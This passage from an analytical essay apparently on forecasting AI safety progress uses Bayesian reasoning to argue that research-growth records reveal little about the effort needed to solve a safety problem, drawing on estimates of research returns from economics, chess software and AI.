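Forecasters who agree on the chance of success may still disagree about the value of more effort. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026), an essay on the chances of a very good future, notes that a single overall probability can combine some credence that success is almost impossible with some that it is very easy. For example, a forecaster might be 20 percent sure that one more doubling will solve the problem and 80 percent sure that no realistic amount of work will. This gives the same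 20 percent chance as the uniform belief in the table, but four extra doublings before the deadline would add nothing to it, compared with 20 percentage points under the uniform belief.

### Why the growth record leaves the odds unchanged

Under Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to a threshold 20 points ahead and one 100 points ahead, then obtains a thirty-year record in which the index rose 10 points per doubling. If the threshold's position does not affect how fast the index rises before reaching it, the record is equally probable under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay even. A longer or more accurate record would have the same ratio.

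Statisticians call a quantity unidentified if even unlimited data of a given kind would not reveal its value. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (Gustafson, 2020) gives the example of an HIV survey in which 699 people tested negative, 52 tested positive and 36 results were missing. The infected share of the sample was 6.6 percent if none of the missing results were positive and 11.2 percent if all of them were. Surveying more people in the same way would give a better estimate of how often results go missing, but would not show how many of the missing results were positive. Similarly, more data on research growth would not reveal a forecaster's threshold.

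The failure to solve the problem so far is a different kind of evidence. If success comes exactly when the index reaches the threshold, this failure rules out every threshold the index has already passed, but it can't be used to distinguish between thresholds still ahead, because they all imply failure up to now.

In Kortum's search model, by contrast, any idea might succeed, so each failure is evidence that the problem is harder. After 1,000 failed ideas, the odds that each idea has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success rather than a 1 in 1,000 chance are 2.7 times what they were at the start.

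Evidence about the problem itself can constrain the probability much more than growth data can. Fusion researchers calculated their thresholds from the physics of hot fuel, and would have reached the same numbers even if their machines had improved half as fast.

The likelihood ratio can differ from 1 if the threshold affects the growth record before anyone reaches it. For example, an index might slow as it approaches a natural limit. If reaching that limit would solve the problem, the slowdown is a sign that the solution is near. But an index can also stall for other reasons, as the tokamak record did after 1996, well short of what a power plant needs.

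Researchers might also move into a field because they think a solution is close. Erdil and colleagues note that research effort may depend on how promising a field looks, so a surge in effort could be evidence that the threshold is near. But it would be evidence of what researchers believe, which a forecaster could learn by asking them.

### What further output would cost

A better argument for growth data is that they limit which thresholds are within reach. If a tenfold improvement would take a million times today's effort, nobody will meet a ten-year deadline for solving a problem that needs one. A forecaster could then rule out reaching the distant thresholds in time without knowing exactly where the true one is. This argument assumes that the safety index will respond to effort as the measured fields did, and that researchers have measured the response precisely enough to rule anything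 out.

The usual measure is the returns to research effort, r, which is the growth rate of output divided by the growth rate of effort when both grow steadily. It equals 1/b in the equation that Bloom and colleagues took from earlier growth models. At r = 1, doubling annual effort eventually doubles output. Raising output tenfold requires annual effort to rise by a factor of 10^(1/r).

Erdil and colleagues re-estimated r from the American productivity data that Bloom and colleagues used, and got 0.245, close to the original result. But when they repeated the estimate on 100 resampled versions of the data, the standard error was 17.4. In six of the 100, more research appeared to slow progress down, which makes r meaningless. Without those six, the estimate is 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06. The estimate is therefore almost useless unless one already believes that research drives productivity,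 in which case it is fairly precise.

The data do little to settle that disagreement. If research had no effect, we would still see evidence at least this strong for an effect about 13 percent of the time. Productivity and research effort rose together so steadily between 1948 and 2014 that the 67 years of data provide only about three years' worth of information for separating the effect of more researchers from the growing difficulty of the work.

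The chess program Stockfish has better records, including the number of tests its developers ran each day. Its efficiency grew 55 percent a year while testing grew 23 percent, and dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4. Erdil and colleagues fitted a full model to the same data and got 0.825. A tenfold improvement would take 2.6 times as much annual effort if r is 2.4, and 16 times as much if r is 0.825.

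They had much less data for four other kinds of software. For each, they had only one average growth rate and measured effort by the number of people publishing papers. The last column below converts their 90 percent ranges into the rise in annual effort that a tenfold improvement would require.

| Software | Median estimate of r | 90 percent range | Rise in effort for a tenfold improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
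| SAT solvers, which check whether logical conditions can all hold at once | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 | 1.4- to 6-fold |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | 0.46 to 3.7 | 1.9- to 150-fold |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.82 to 2.4 | 2.6- to 17-fold |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 | 0.25 to 3.1 | 2.1- to 12,000-fold |

These ranges could rule out some thresholds for SAT solvers, but they rule out very little for linear programming. One growth rate still narrowed the range for computer vision from about 1,400-fold, before any data, to 3-fold, though it would not have narrowed a belief about a threshold at all.

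Estimates made since then are no more precise. In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) used similar methods for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 percent range for language models is 1.1 to 3.2, and the other two ranges include values below 1. Ho and Whitfill warn that counting papers in one field misses ideas borrowed from another. Language models, for instance, rely on a technique that came largely from computer vision.

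Ho and Whitfill also tried using OpenAI's staff and computing power to measure research effort, and their figures imply an r of about 0.96. They divide r by three for the case where the number of researchers grows but computing power doesn't. A tenfold improvement would then take more than a thousand times as many researchers.

Output growth is just as uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of how fast AI algorithms are becoming more efficient, from 1.5-fold a year for the initial training of small models to tenfold a year for the whole development process. If effort grew as fast as in the OpenAI calculation, r would be 0.35 with the lowest estimate and 2.0 with the highest. Cunningham and colleagues also found no data on how much AI companies spend on running AI systems to do research, which is a growing part of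 the effort.

Modellers who need a value of r have to work around this. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, uses an r of 1.25 for software, based on the work of Erdil and colleagues, but allows for about tenfold uncertainty in the parameter it derives from that value.

The value of r also affects the deadline. Once AI does all AI research, better AI amounts to a larger research workforce. Progress then accelerates if r is above 1 and gradually slows if r is below 1. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) averaged the central estimates of Ho and Whitfill and calculated that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if nothing else held it back.

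However, the existing ranges for r allow either outcome, and the estimates have known biases in both directions. Chan and colleagues note that past gains may owe more to growing computing power than the estimates assume, which would make r too high. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make r too low.

### Noise and sudden leaps

Growth records also show how much progress fluctuates. A forecaster who knows the threshold needs this information, but it matters much less when the threshold is uncertain. The normal distribution in the first table gave a 9 percent chance of success. That chance rises to 10 percent if fluctuations could put the index about one doubling ahead of or behind its trend by the deadline, and to 13 percent if they could amount to two doublings. Measuring the fluctuations perfectly would therefore move this forecast by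 only a few percentage points. The forecaster would also have to assume that fluctuations in the index reflect fluctuations in progress on the problem, and not just in how researchers measure it.

Smooth growth is evidence against a sudden leap, and so against an unexpected solution, but the strength of that evidence depends on the length of the record. If a field has a 5 percent chance of a leap each year, it has a 60 percent chance of going ten years without one. Ten smooth years therefore favour the hypothesis that leaps never happen over a 5 percent yearly chance by only 1.7 to 1. Forty smooth years would favour it by about 8 to 1, but AI safety benchmarks are too new to have such a record.

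The Stockfish data show how hard it is to predict jumps from past growth. Erdil and colleagues tested their model by fitting it to the first 80 percent of the data and predicting the rest. They chose that cut-off so that the fitted part included the jump of 2020, which a model fitted only to earlier data would have missed. Even when fitted to all the data, the model rarely produces a jump as large as the real one.

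Extending the argument to a safety problem requires two further assumptions, that researchers will keep working in much the same way and that a solution would appear as a leap in the index. The series of mathematical problems solved in 2026 gives reason to doubt the first assumption, because a new kind of researcher solved them. The second is false if the tools improve steadily but a solution still depends on one missing idea.

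### Priors from other fields

Growth data from other fields could also serve as a prior, or starting belief. A forecaster with no record of progress on a safety problem could treat the problem as a random draw from the fields that economists have studied.

This prior gives a very wide range for the effort that further output requires. Bloom and colleagues found values of b from 0.2 for chips to 7.2 for corn seed, so a tenfold improvement could take anywhere from 1.6 times to about 16 million times the cumulative effort to date.

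Research productivity also varies widely between companies. Among 1,712 American companies followed over two decades, with sales as the measure of output, it fell on average but rose in 22 percent of them. Studying more fields would show how much fields differ without reducing the differences, so the prior can become narrower only if the forecaster knows which fields the safety problem resembles.

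Setting a prior for the threshold also requires data on past problems with both a growth record and a known point of solution. Suppose a historian collected such problems and found that 60 percent of those in fast-improving fields took fewer than five further doublings of effort to solve, compared with 30 percent in slow-improving fields. A forecaster who thinks a safety problem is equally likely to belong to either kind of field starts with a 45 percent chance that it will take fewer than five doublings. If a growth record then shows that the field is improving fast, the chance rises to 60 percent.

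In this example, the growth record carries information about the threshold, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. Florens and Simoni (2021) show in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* that when a prior links an unidentified quantity to a measurable one, data on the measurable quantity can be informative about the unidentified one. *The Bayesian Way* (2025), a guide to Bayesian statistics, also notes that a lack of identification does not by itself rule out learning.

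The growth record only showed the forecaster which group the problem belonged to. The 60 percent came from the historian's collection, and more growth data could not change it. Gustafson states that, in general, once the measurable quantity is known, beliefs about the unidentified one are exactly those the prior specifies for that value.

The forecaster must also assume that the safety problem is typical of its group. If there is an even chance that it is, and the growth rate is irrelevant if it isn't, the figure falls from 60 to about 53 percent. The historian's collection is also hypothetical, because growth studies contain no solved problems and the records of conjectures contain no index. Fusion has both, but it is a single case.

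A forecaster who builds this kind of prior could also create a connection by accident. Gustafson gave even odds to the assumption that the missing HIV results were no more likely to be positive than the rest, which the survey can't test. After he added the data, the probability of this assumption rose to 79 percent. The increase came from his priors, which he had meant to be neutral. Under his prior for the case without the assumption, such a small share of missing results was unlikely, so observing it made the assumption more probable.

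Someone could seem to learn from growth data that a threshold is near purely because of how they specified their starting beliefs. They could check by changing only the assumed link between growth and thresholds and seeing whether the conclusion changes.

### Which data bear on which assumption

Experiments could improve some inputs to a forecast. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and comparing what they achieve, which would show how far computing power limits progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying both computing power and labour or, more cheaply, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice as much of each. The results would give a better estimate of r, but the threshold would still need another source.

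| Assumption in the forecast | Data that bear on it | How strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Effort causes the output to rise | Growth records; experiments that vary effort | Weakly for the American economy, somewhat better for computer chess; experiments could be much stronger |
| How much effort a given improvement takes | Records of effort and output | Moderately in a few fields; in others the answer is uncertain by a factor of a hundred or more |
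| How much progress fluctuates | A long growth record | Strongly for the index, if conditions stay the same |
| Sudden leaps are rare | A long growth record | Weakly, unless the record covers several decades |
| The index tracks the problem | Tests in new situations; real incidents | Growth records, not at all; other evidence, moderately at best |
| Where the threshold lies | Theory of the problem; failure so far; similar problems already solved | Growth records, not at all without an assumed link; theory, strongly where it exists |
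| The safety problem resembles past ones | Comparison with solved problems | Weakly, because few have both an index and a known point of solution |
| How much effort comes before the deadline | Budgets, hiring and past growth in effort | Moderately for a few years ahead, weakly after that |
| When the deadline falls | Trends in AI capabilities; estimates of r for AI research | Weakly, since the estimates allow both acceleration and slowdown |
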